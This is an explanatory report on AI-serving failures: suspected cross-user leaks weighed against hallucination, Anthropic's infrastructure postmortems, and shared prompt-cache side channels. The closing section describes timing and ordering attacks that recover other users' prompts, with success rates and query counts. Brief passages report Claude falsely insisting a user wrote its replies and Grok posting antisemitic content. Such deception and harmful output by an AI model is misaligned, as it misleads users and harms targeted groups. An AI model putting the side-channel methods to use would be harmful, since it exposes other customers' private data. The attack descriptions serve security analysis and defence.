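A base score reflects the harm a flaw can do when it occurs, regardless of how often it occurs, so the score would have been the same if Google had misdelivered one reply in ten. To judge their exposure, customers need a rate and a list of affected requests. GitHub supplied both to the Copilot users it emailed, but Google's bulletin provides neither to other Vertex AI customers.

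## Unconfirmed reports of strangers' text in AI replies

The Copilot users who complained in September 2025 about replies unrelated to their questions had received other people's answers. Users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and the coding tool Cursor have made similar complaints, but no company has publicly confirmed that any of these involved another person's data. Some of the replies were probably hallucinations, text that a model makes up, which users may be unable to tell from a stranger's document. One user has withdrawn his claim.

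### The Claude disruption of 5 June 2026

Five Claude models began returning more errors than usual at 15:08 UTC on 5 June 2026, according to Anthropic's incident report, which VPNCentral summarises in *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* (2026). Opus 4.6 recovered first, at 15:25, and Opus 4.5 last, at 17:29. Anthropic closed the incident at 18:27. It described "elevated errors" and did not mention any exposure of customer data.

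Anthropic's updates that afternoon, reproduced in IsDown's *Elevated errors on many Claude models* (2026), do not quite fit this timeline. At 17:13 Anthropic wrote that success rates were back to normal on all models, sixteen minutes before the recovery time it later gave for Opus 4.5. At 15:43 it announced that it had identified the problem, but it did not describe it in any of these updates.

*AI API security* (2026), first published that day by the browser-security company cside, collects users' reports of replies that had nothing to do with their prompts. In one widely shared case, a person's task appeared in a stranger's reply, and several users said they had ruled out a bug in their own software. *突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, described a screenshot in which Claude was writing an article about sport in Colombia for someone who had not asked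 for one. According to TechRound (2026), Moritz Wallawitsch of the company RogoAI wrote on X that Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software calls Claude, "is leaking customer data". These articles draw on a small set of posts, and one article quotes another, so they add little to the posts themselves.

On 7 June 新智元 reported that Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied a leak. TechRound wrote a few days after the disruption that Anthropic was investigating the claim, but gave no source. Anthropic said in its first status update on 5 June that it was investigating "this issue", meaning the errors, and TechRound may have taken this to mean the leak. cside updated its article in August and still described the leak as unconfirmed. None of these accounts mentions a finding by Anthropic or a notice to affected customers. GitHub took at least four weeks to send its notice in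 2025, so the lack of one in the first few days is only weak evidence against a leak.

Outsiders could only guess at the cause. As an early interpretation, cside suggested that software shared between customers had mixed up their data under heavy load, perhaps because a cancelled request left data behind, as in the ChatGPT leak of 2023. cside sells monitoring for web browsers, so it has an interest in the subject, though it says its product could not have prevented such a fault.

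It also listed a collision between cache keys as a possible cause. In a KV cache, this would mean that two different prompts produced the same hash, and one user's request picked up results computed from the other's text. It is very unlikely to happen by chance. With n stored blocks and a well-designed hash of b bits, the probability of any collision is about

$$P\approx\frac{n^{2}}{2^{\,b+1}}$$

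which for a trillion blocks and 128 bits is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. A programming error, such as leaving part of the prompt out of the hash, is far more plausible.

A KV-cache fault should also look different from misrouting. If a proxy misroutes a reply, the user gets a complete answer to someone else's question. If the stack loads the wrong KV cache, the model writes a new reply as though the stranger's text had opened the user's conversation, so the reply would probably mix the two. The June screenshots, as the articles describe them, look more like misrouting, but they could also have occurred without any data moving between users.

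### How a model can invent a stranger's document

Because each token depends on all the text before it, the probability that a model answers a prompt c with the tokens x₁ to x_T is

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T\mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid c,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If a fault in the serving stack leaves c empty, the first token is close to a random choice, but each later token has to fit the ones before it. After a few words the text has a language, a topic and a format, and the model continues it as fluently as it would continue a real request. The result can be a business report, a piece of code or half a conversation, and nothing in the text shows that the model received no request.

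On 29 May 2025 a security researcher who writes as requilence (2025) reported that he could see replies meant for other OpenAI users. He had been using an OpenAI model to transcribe audio files close to the 1,500-second limit, and instead of a transcript he got fluent text on unrelated subjects in several languages. One reply was a detailed financial analysis, partly in Cyrillic, of an obscure company in Kazakhstan. He asked ChatGPT for the same report with web search turned off, and its reply stated that it had no financial statements for the company. He took this as proof that the analysis came from a real user's session with web search turned on.

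The test could not prove that. It showed that ChatGPT, when asked a question, would say if it didn't know the answer, but a model that has received no question continues the document it has started.

OpenAI sent requilence only an automated acknowledgement until he published a warning, without technical details, on 15 July. It replied the next day, 48 days after his report. A bug had cut over-long audio to an empty query, and OpenAI said the fix was already live. requilence then rechecked the financial analysis and found that most of its figures were round and did not match public filings. He withdrew the claim and apologised. His mistake was understandable, because he had supplied many minutes of real speech and the service had returned no error.

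In late July 2026, users found that Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, sometimes produced strange text when a message broke off as though more were coming. Some of the replies looked like other people's prompts, and a popular theory held that Claude was leaking them. Nicholls (2026) generated several hundred such replies for *What Claude Saw Below*. They included a medical journal's rejection letter for a study he had never run and a request to rewrite a children's story about a duck.

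Nicholls, a psychologist who studies how chatbots reinforce delusions, thinks a leak is "vanishingly unlikely", though he cannot disprove it. The supposed users' messages contained phrases Claude often uses, and many replies included details of his own life from Claude's memory of earlier chats. Developers also train chat models on large numbers of user messages, so a model can write a new one without retrieving a real one. Anthropic had made no public comment when he wrote, but from 2 August he could no longer trigger the effect reliably in Opus 5.

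Claude's phrasing, which he relies on, is good evidence that a text is not a leaked prompt, because people write prompts. It is much weaker evidence against misrouting, since a misrouted reply is also written by a model and would contain the same phrases. The round numbers in the Kazakh report are also weak evidence against misrouting, because they could have come from a model's poor answer to a real customer. The strongest evidence in that case was OpenAI's account of the bug, which explains why the failures occurred with files close to the length limit.

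Either misrouting or a fault that emptied or cut off prompts on 5 June would have given many customers unrelated replies within the same few hours. The timing of the reports therefore suggests a fault in the serving stack, but does not show which kind. Opus 4.8 was among the models that failed that afternoon.

### A notebook from Gemini and a health record from ChatGPT

hCaptcha's *Verifying Security Issues in Generative AI APIs* (February 2026) examined whether Google's Gemini API had leaked a stranger's prompt. hCaptcha makes tests that distinguish people from bots. When its researchers deliberately pushed the API into an error state, it returned a long programming notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, about classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers had sent nothing about programming and could find no identical text online. They also thought their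 method of causing the error could plausibly expose a fault in how the service handled memory.

The notebook itself had many signs of invention. It imported a piece of software from a module that does not exist, and it reported results from steps that should have crashed. At one point it built a table of 40,000 rows and 146,144 columns. At eight bytes per number the table would need

$$40{,}000\times146{,}144\times8\approx4.7\times10^{10}\ \text{bytes}$$

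or about 47 GB, more than most personal computers can hold. The notebook printed the table's dimensions, as if the table existed, and reported running out of memory only in later steps. hCaptcha pointed out that a real notebook can look this way too, because people edit cells after running them and paste together the results of several attempts.

Google could not reproduce the behaviour and eventually concluded that it might be a hallucination, which hCaptcha accepts is possible. Hallucination seems the likelier explanation, since the film reviews appear to come from a well-known public dataset, and a model could easily have seen many similar notebooks using it in training. hCaptcha published the notebook in full, whereas cside refused to publish the June screenshots in case they contained a customer's data.

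The best evidence of a real leak comes from a report to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, where companies pay people for finding security flaws. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, says that during ordinary use ChatGPT gave him what looked like another person's health records. Reviewers closed his first report as not reproducible. After he filed more, they reopened it and told him that an internal review had validated the underlying technical issue, which occurred only in narrow conditions. OpenAI fixed the issue, rated it P1 (critical), and paid him $2,000.

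His account contradicts itself about what OpenAI confirmed. In the abstract, he writes that the company confirmed the data belonged to another user. In a later passage, he writes that OpenAI confirmed neither this nor that the text contained any personal or health information. The published text still carries a warning not to publish it before OpenAI approves, so it may combine passages from different drafts. The later passage is safer to rely on because it agrees with the wording attributed to OpenAI, which refers only to output that "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information".

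The rating and the payment show that OpenAI found a real fault and took it seriously, but not what the fault was. It could have been a bug that fed the model an empty or damaged prompt. A company would have less reason to rate such a bug critical, though, so this report deserves more weight than hCaptcha's. Uzonyi offers two possible causes, a mix-up in the prompt cache or a search of uploaded files that went beyond one user's account. He uses the second to explain why the text resembled an uploaded file, but he did not test either.

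### What would settle a case

The usual way to weigh such evidence is Bayes' rule. For a piece of evidence E,

$$\frac{P(\text{leak}\mid E)}{P(\text{invention}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{leak})}{P(\text{invention})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{leak})}{P(E\mid\text{invention})}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly the evidence favours a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that one report in a hundred concerns a real leak, and that specific names and file paths appear in 90% of leaked texts and 45% of invented ones. Finding such details doubles the odds, which raises the probability of a leak from 1% to about 2%. Suppose instead that the provider finds an unusual sentence from the reported text in a prompt that another customer sent a minute earlier, and that an invented text would produce such a match one time in a million. The odds become about 10,000 to 1 in favour of a leak.

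Users who report leaks mostly rely on specific detail, which is the weak kind of evidence. The stronger kinds are usually in other hands.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual string in the reply, such as an email address or project name | The person who received the reply | Little until someone traces it to an owner |
| The same text in another customer's prompt or reply | The provider, if it keeps them, or the other customer | A leak, almost conclusively |
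| The prompt the model actually received | The company running the model | Invention, if the prompt was empty or cut off |
| The times and identifiers of both requests | The provider and any company reselling the model | Whether one request could have affected the other |
| Recognition by the other person | That person, whom usually only the provider can identify | A leak, if they wrote the text or asked for it and never published it |

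A real name or address in a reply is not enough to show that another user's text leaked, because it could come from training data or a web search. The person it belongs to must also have sent that text to the same service or received it from there. Timing also helps identify the source. A proxy that misroutes replies mixes up requests made close together, and a prompt cache typically holds text for minutes or hours, whereas training data is usually months old. Working alone, a recipient can only check whether the text mentions events that took place after the model's training ended.

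hCaptcha argues that a provider should find it easy to check whether any user had sent a long, unique prompt, because it probably stores prompts or their hashes. A stored hash of the whole prompt works only if the recipient has the whole prompt, exactly as its owner sent it. The Gemini notebook broke off when the reply reached its length limit, so a hash of the full text could not have matched it. Searching for a fragment requires the stored text itself, or hashes of short blocks.

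Customers who ask providers to store nothing give up some of this evidence. In July 2026, milesrichardson-edb, *Potential session/cache leakage between workspace instances or consumer accounts*, reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had suddenly asked a user what kind of bricks he wanted for his Minecraft temple. His company's workspace had a zero-retention agreement, so Anthropic should have had no stored text to search. His own records showed that a tool had earlier listed the files of a programming library, including one called minecraft.py. This makes it more likely that Claude made up the question, though the filename does little to explain why it mentioned a temple.

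Companies usually verify a bug report by repeating the request, but this is a poor test for a leak because the result depends on what other customers are doing at that moment, which an engineer cannot recreate. At the rate GitHub reported for Copilot, an engineer who repeated an ordinary request 1,000 times would have had a 0.9% chance of seeing a misdelivered reply. Uzonyi proposes that someone with access to the logs should examine any report containing specific personal data before a company closes it as not reproducible. That seems right, and the extra work would be modest if reviewers began with reports that include a request identifier and a time.

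Checking logs also helps only if they cover the right part of the system. In *Foreign code in agent response*, a Cursor forum thread, an employee wrote that the logs for a session containing unfamiliar code were tied entirely to the user's own account, and concluded that the model had made the code up. This is better than a bare denial, but those logs would look the same if a cache had supplied the wrong text, or if a proxy at another company running the model had swapped replies. To rule out these possibilities, Cursor would need to search for the unfamiliar code in other customers' traffic and ask its suppliers to do the same.

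The provider holds most of the decisive evidence and has the most to lose from a leak. To deny one convincingly, it would therefore need to state what it searched, over what period, and whether the model received the user's full prompt. After the 5 June disruption, Anthropic could have compared the prompts of users who posted screenshots with what its models received. The published accounts of the disruption do not mention such a comparison.

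### Why the model's own explanation is not evidence

People who receive strange text often ask the model where it came from. *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed* (canardleteer, July 2026) describes a Cursor session on a Linux computer for a project in the Rust programming language. Without any new instruction, the agent began looking for files in a stranger's folder on a Mac and wrote a design document in Chinese for an unrelated shopping application. Cursor's staff replied that it was a hallucination. The user then quoted the same model's analysis that the username and file names were "oddly specific for pure invention" and that text from elsewhere may have entered the conversation.

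The model could not determine whether a leak had occurred. During a conversation, it has access to the conversation's text and its tools' output, but not to the provider's caches, proxies or logs. If a fault put a stranger's text into its input, that text would look like any other part of the conversation. If the model invented the text, it would have access to its own earlier words but could only infer why it had written them. Asked whether there was a leak, it would produce a plausible answer in either case, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to one. A leading question can push the answer either way.

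A model's denial is equally weak evidence. When Nicholls asked Claude about its strange replies, it falsely insisted that he had written them.

The log of the agent's actions was more useful, and canardleteer found no web search in it that could have brought in the foreign text. The stranger's file paths first appeared in the model's request to open a file. None of those files existed on the user's computer, and every attempt to read them failed. So the agent had not read a stranger's files there, but it is unclear from the log whether the model invented the paths or received them from elsewhere in the serving stack. An employee filed a ticket for a closer look, and the user wrote in their last message that nobody had followed up.

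## Infrastructure faults that changed Claude's answers, 2025 and 2026

In late August 2025, some people who asked Claude a question in English may have received an answer with a Thai greeting in the middle. Anthropic traced the greeting, which could have been mistaken for text from another user's conversation, to a configuration error on some of its servers. Two other faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers in the same weeks, and another did so in spring 2026. The model's weights stayed the same throughout.

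Loading the same frozen model file does not guarantee identical answers. Users had complained before that Claude was getting worse. In a reply that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic wrote that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same frozen file and ran the same software, and that "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen." By 2025, though, Anthropic was running Claude on three kinds of chip (Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium), each of which needs its own optimisations. It sold the model through its own service, Amazon's Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and aimed for the same quality everywhere.

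Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, explains what went wrong and describes the company's infrastructure in unusual detail. The dates below are for Anthropic's own service.

| Fault | Models affected | Dates | Published share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to long-context servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
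| Unlikely tokens received high probabilities | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; 25 August to 2 September | None |
| The most likely token went missing | Haiku 3.5; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 26 August; withdrawn 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | None |

### Short requests on long-context servers

In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a context window (the most text a model can take into account at once) of one million tokens, and had set up separate servers for it. From 5 August its routing software sent some ordinary short requests to those servers, which gave worse answers. Each reply still went to the person who had asked for it, so nobody's data leaked.

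Anthropic has not explained why those servers did badly on short requests. They may have used a setting, such as a compressed KV cache or a different way of tracking each token's position, that helps a model read very long documents but makes it somewhat worse on short ones.

The fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, the software that spreads traffic across machines, that unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. Anthropic found that in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used its coding agent, Claude Code, during this period had at least one message handled by the wrong type of server. The risk depended heavily on where a customer had bought access to the model, as the share of misrouted requests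 peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

The misrouting affected some users of Anthropic's own service much more than others because the routing was "sticky". Once a request went to the wrong server, later requests in the conversation were likely to go there too. Routers commonly keep a conversation on one server so that it can reuse its cache.

Suppose 1,000 users each send 50 requests in one conversation, and 400 of the 50,000 requests (0.8%) go to the wrong servers. If the router chose at random for each request, about 331 users would get at least one bad answer, and most of those would get only one or two. If it chose once per conversation, eight users would get 50 bad answers each and the other 992 would get none. The error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, eight users would be sure the model was broken while the others would see no problem.

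Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. It finished the rollout on its own platform and on Vertex AI by 16 September, with Bedrock due to follow by 18 September. On 9 September, it had told users on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that the bug affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests between 5 August and 4 September, with a growing impact from 29 August. That may be fair as an average for the month, but it gave users no indication that the share had peaked at 16%.

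### Thai characters in English answers

The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own service. TPUs are chips that Google designs for running neural networks. An optimisation meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in the context. The results included Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions and obvious syntax errors in code.

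Anthropic noticed this fault first. In its initial notice, reproduced in Willison (2025), it reported that Opus 4.1 had been degraded for some requests from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August, or 56.5 hours. Anthropic blamed a new version of its inference software and warned of "lower intelligence", malformed replies and problems with tools in Claude Code. Willison found the notice remarkable because complaints that models have got worse so often turn out to be unfounded. The dates match those of the second fault. Anthropic had withdrawn the new software from Opus 4.1 by 28 August, but Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted text until 2 September.

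Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. This should catch a Thai word in an English reply, but would not catch an unlikely English word or a wrong digit. The same kind of fault could presumably produce those errors too, and a user would be more likely to believe them.

### How the most likely token went missing

The third fault was in the sampler, the software that chooses each token. For every position in a reply, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The sampler then picks one at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic uses top-p sampling, which ignores the long tail of very unlikely tokens. If the tokens in order of probability are p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on, the sampler keeps the first m of them, where m is the smallest number for which

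$$p_1+p_2+\dots+p_m\ \ge\ P$$

and the threshold P is typically 0.99 or 0.999.

To do this, the sampler must know which tokens are the most likely. A full sort is slow when a model is spread over dozens of chips, so Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k. It quickly finds roughly the k most likely tokens but can make mistakes among the least likely of them, which seldom matter. A latent bug in XLA, the compiler that translates code into TPU instructions, made the shortcut return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the most likely token could be dropped.

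Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 as the next word and "Lyon" 0.02. If the sampler loses "Paris", it has to choose among what is left, and the chance of "Lyon" becomes roughly

$$\frac{0.02}{1-0.95}=0.40$$

The model would normally write something other than "Paris" one time in twenty, but it does so every time when the fault removes that token. Losing a token therefore does the most damage where the model is most confident.

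A workaround for a different bug had hidden this one for some time. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, a setting at which the sampler should always choose that token. Engineers added the workaround and later traced the problem to number formats. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler carried out some steps in 32 bits because the chip's vector processors work natively in that format. Two steps could then hold different values for the same probability. For example, 0.4012 rounds to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format. If one step computes the highest probability as 0.4012 and the next searches the rounded values for tokens at least that likely, it finds none.

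On 26 August Anthropic deployed new sampling code that corrected the mismatch. Its engineers believed this fixed the root cause, so they removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the fault in approximate top-k.

According to Anthropic, that fault's behaviour changed depending on which operations ran just before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Engineers confirmed the fault only in Haiku 3.5. They withdrew the new code from Opus 3 after users' reports fitted the pattern, and from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4.

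Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k, after finding that it was no longer much slower, and moved more of the calculation to 32 bits. The fix changed Claude's output a little, and Anthropic warned that the exact version might include slightly different tokens near the threshold, so a few customers might want to adjust their settings.

*Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (InfoQ, 2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests", which check small pieces of code against known right answers. The code that Anthropic published for the compiler bug only printed its results, and the company's remedies relied mostly on more evaluations of the whole model. Hearn has a good point about this bug, because a test can calculate the most likely tokens exactly and compare them with the code's output. The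 test would still have had to use the batch sizes and configurations that triggered the bug, and it would have passed on an ordinary processor, where the same code gave correct results.

### Why detection took weeks

Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when reports had become more frequent and persistent. Its normal checks had found nothing. Before releasing a change to everyone, Anthropic runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, has engineers try the model by hand, and releases the change to a small "canary" group of users.

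Part of the explanation is that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to the postmortem quoted in Willison (2025). A model that writes one wrong token in a program may correct it a few lines later. The final answer then passes the test, though a user watching the output would have seen the error.

A fault that affects few requests is also very hard to see in an average score. Suppose an evaluation normally has a success rate of p, and a fault lowers that rate by d on a share f of requests. The overall drop is only f × d, and for it to exceed twice the random error the evaluation needs about

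$$n=p(1-p)\left(\frac{2}{f\,d}\right)^{2}$$

runs. With a normal success rate of 80% and a fall of 20 percentage points on the affected requests, a fault that touches 0.8% of traffic takes about 250,000 runs to detect. At 16% it takes about 625. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest why an ordinary evaluation could have missed the routing fault for most of August.

They also assume that the tests run on the same machines as users' requests. An evaluation on a correctly configured test server would never detect a routing error, however many times Anthropic ran it. The company has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and has developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones.

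Running Claude on three kinds of hardware also made diagnosis harder. Each fault had different symptoms and occurred at a different rate on each platform, so no single cause was clear from the reports. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind quoted by InfoQ, wondered whether using three platforms was worth the loss in speed and customer experience. Anthropic says it needs them for capacity and to serve users around the world. Fewer platforms would have simplified the diagnosis but might not have prevented much. The routing fault had nothing to do with the type of chip, and a company that used only TPUs could have had the other two faults on all its traffic.

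Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the work. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the exchanges that had gone wrong. GitHub faced a similar trade-off when it had no stored replies to help it trace the Copilot misdeliveries. In Anthropic's case, users could help because they had seen the bad answers. Anthropic said detailed reports from the community helped it isolate the faults, and asked people to keep sending them.

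### An agent without its earlier reasoning, spring 2026

Claude Code users complained again about its quality in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three separate changes. Two were decisions that worked as designed but turned out badly. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long pauses made the program look frozen, and it reversed this on 7 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

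The remaining change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history and sends it back with each new request, so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. If a session is idle for more than an hour, the prompt cache no longer holds that history, and the model has to process all of it again on the next request. In comments reported by InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the extreme example of a user with 900,000 tokens of history, for whom one message after a break could use up a significant part of a usage allowance.

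Anthropic's solution was meant to drop the old reasoning once, on the first request after the break, and then go back to sending the full reasoning history. From 26 March, however, the program dropped it on every later turn as well. With each request, it had the service keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, that counted as a new turn, and even the reasoning behind the current step was lost. Claude went on editing files and running commands with less and less record of why it had chosen to. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices.

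The bug probably also made sessions more expensive. Removing a block of reasoning changes the prompt from that point on, so the next request could not reuse the cache beyond it. Anthropic believes these repeated cache misses explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The faulty code got past human and automated reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and trial use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments then hid the problem, one by suppressing the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Anthropic later had Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 review the faulty changes along with the surrounding code, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

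Willison (2026) counted 11 stale sessions open on his computer after closing dozens more a few days earlier, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones, although Anthropic had called them a corner case. Heavy users were probably the most exposed, as they had been to sticky routing in 2025. Anthropic has promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, and to be more gradual in releasing changes that might affect quality.

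Anthropic traced all three problems to its products and said that its API and inference layer were unaffected. This distinction is useful to engineers because the model ran correctly on the text it received. Developers who called the model directly saw no change, so testing it through the API would not have revealed the faults. Claude Code is still part of the serving stack, however, because it sits between the user and the model and controls what text the model receives.

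Outside Anthropic, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing first, with shallower reasoning. InfoQ notes that her findings closely fit Anthropic's explanation, though the postmortem does not verify all of them. Her data came from real work rather than a controlled test, so they can't be used to separate the effect of the bug from that of the lower reasoning setting.

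### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Neither postmortem reports a measured change in Claude's refusals or other safety behaviour. Anthropic normally runs safety evaluations before deploying a change, but it has published no scores from the servers affected in 2025. Laurenzo studied how Claude worked, and the other outside accounts are about quality. It is therefore unknown whether Claude helped with more dangerous requests, or refused more harmless ones, while the faults were active.

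The missing-token fault is the most likely to have had some effect. If the most probable first word of a reply begins a refusal, a sampler that drops that word has to start the reply differently. The new opening might lead to an answer or to a differently worded refusal, and even if Claude began to answer, it might still refuse a sentence later. The 2026 bug could have mattered differently, because an agent that had worked out why it should leave a file alone would have lost that reasoning, although the user's instructions remained in the conversation.

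A normal score on a safety evaluation would have been weak reassurance. If a model wrongly helps with 1% of dangerous requests and a fault raises that to 5% on 0.8% of traffic, the overall rate rises from 1% to 1.032%. By the formula above, detecting that difference would take nearly 400,000 test prompts.

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. xAI apologised in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), and blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot that was active for 16 hours. xAI said the update contained obsolete code that left Grok "susceptible" to users' posts, including extremist ones, and that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, xAI also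 said that an "unintended action" had given Grok instructions such as not being afraid to offend the politically correct. But Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had publicly updated Grok's instructions only days earlier, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". She thought that Grok's training and the material it drew on had probably contributed too. Both accounts could be partly true. Instructions can change what a model writes without changing its weights, but its training affects how far it follows them, so xAI's claim that the model played no part is hard to accept in full.

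## Leaks through shared prompt caches

A shared prompt cache can leak part of one customer's text even when every component works as designed, unlike the faults in Claude's serving stack, which changed its answers through software behavior that Anthropic's engineers had not intended. Each customer still gets the right reply, and the only sign of the leak is that a reply arrives sooner than it otherwise would. This is a side channel, an indirect signal that reveals information the system was not meant to disclose, and researchers have studied it since 2024.

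### Why a fast reply reveals something

A cached prefix shortens the time to first token, because the engine has only the rest of the prompt left to process. That time is roughly

$$T\approx w+c\,(n-h)$$

where n is the number of tokens in the prompt, h is the number at its beginning that the cache already holds, c is the processing time per token, and w covers everything else, such as the network and the queue. In Addagada's test, reusing 2,119 tokens saved 116.8 milliseconds, so c was about 0.055 milliseconds for that small model on one GPU.

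A user who knows how long a similar prompt normally takes can estimate from the response time how much of their prompt was already cached. If that is more than the user's own earlier requests can explain, someone else who shares the cache has recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

This works much better for long texts than for short ones. The engine vLLM stores results in blocks of 16 tokens. By the figure above, one block saves about 0.9 milliseconds, which is less than the normal variation in internet latency. A 10,000-token document saves about 550 milliseconds, which a person could notice without statistics.

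The observer needs to have the text already, because a fast reply only confirms a guess. Confirmation can still be damaging, since a company might learn that a rival's lawyers have uploaded a particular merger agreement. Many applications also put users' details into a fixed template, so an observer who knows the template has only a few words to guess. Recovering an unknown prompt is much harder, because the match must be exact from the first token and a text could continue in so many ways.

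In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) treat whether a given text is in the cache as the basic question. They prove that if an observer can hardly ever answer it, the observer can learn almost nothing about which of several equally long texts a victim sent, provided that the service reads prompts only to look them up in the cache. The reverse does not hold, since an observer who can confirm a text may still be unable to extract one.

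### Attacks in the laboratory

In September 2024 Song and colleagues warned the developers of several open-source tools, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers, that shared caches leak information through response times. They had tested the open-source engine SGLang on their own machines and could tell with 99% accuracy whether a single token had come from the cache. This let them recover system prompts, the hidden instructions that an application's developer writes, with an average accuracy of 89.0%. Each recovered token took 111 queries on average.

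Their experiment with documents is closer to how a real leak might happen. Following DeepSeek's guidelines, they built an application that summarised documents using its public service. Every user's request reached DeepSeek through the developer's single account, so all users shared a cache. A simulated victim submitted 200 documents of roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens, half of them from a list that another user was trying to detect. With only ordinary access to the application, the second user identified the listed documents with 89% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

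Half of the victim's documents were on the watched list, so most alarms were correct. A smaller share would be correct if the observer were looking for something rarer. Suppose a rival of an investment firm checks 1,000 company reports, of which the firm has uploaded one. At the same error rates, the rival would get about 50 false alarms and at most one correct one, so less than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

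In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented PromptPeek, an attack that used the order of replies, rather than response times, to tell which requests had matched the cache. This worked because SGLang's scheduler served requests with the longest cached match first. They tested the attack on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a single GPU and reported average success rates of 95% when the attacker knew nothing in advance, 98% when the attacker knew the user's input but not the template, and 99% when the attacker knew the template.

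These rates count partial recoveries as successes. The hardest set contained 180 irregular prompts from a marketplace. Without prior knowledge, the attack recovered 56 of them in full and 102 in part, and failed on 22. When the attacker knew the template, the attack recovered 170 in full. In one example, the attack took 60 requests to learn the gender, age, weight and height entered in a health template. Unusual words took far more requests. Recovering the opening of "Frankish" took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with it.

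PromptPeek became less effective once more than about 200 simulated users shared the server, because their requests pushed older entries out of GPU memory. Each user sent about one request every four minutes, so 200 users produced less than one request per second. Many commercial machines are presumably busier, though some also keep caches in ordinary memory, where entries last longer. Wu and colleagues did not test the attack on a public cloud, where the attacker's request may reach a different GPU from the victim's. ByteDance, where several of them work, acknowledged the problem.

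In *InputSnatch*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) simulated a medical question service with a fixed template. They recovered the exact disease a user had asked about in 62% of cases, but a precise description of the symptoms in only 13.5%. Disease names come from a fairly short list, while people describe symptoms in many ways. In a simulated legal service with a semantic cache, which reuses answers to similar questions, they recovered the meaning of 43% to 100% of queries, depending on the type.

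*OptiLeak* (2026) argues that earlier studies understate the danger because they did not consider an attacker who optimises the method, and so suggested that extraction needs an impractical number of requests. The warning is fair, since a published request count is at best an upper limit on the number an attacker needs. Even with fewer requests, the attacker must share a cache with the victim, and laboratory tests can't show which commercial services allow that.

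### Which commercial services shared caches

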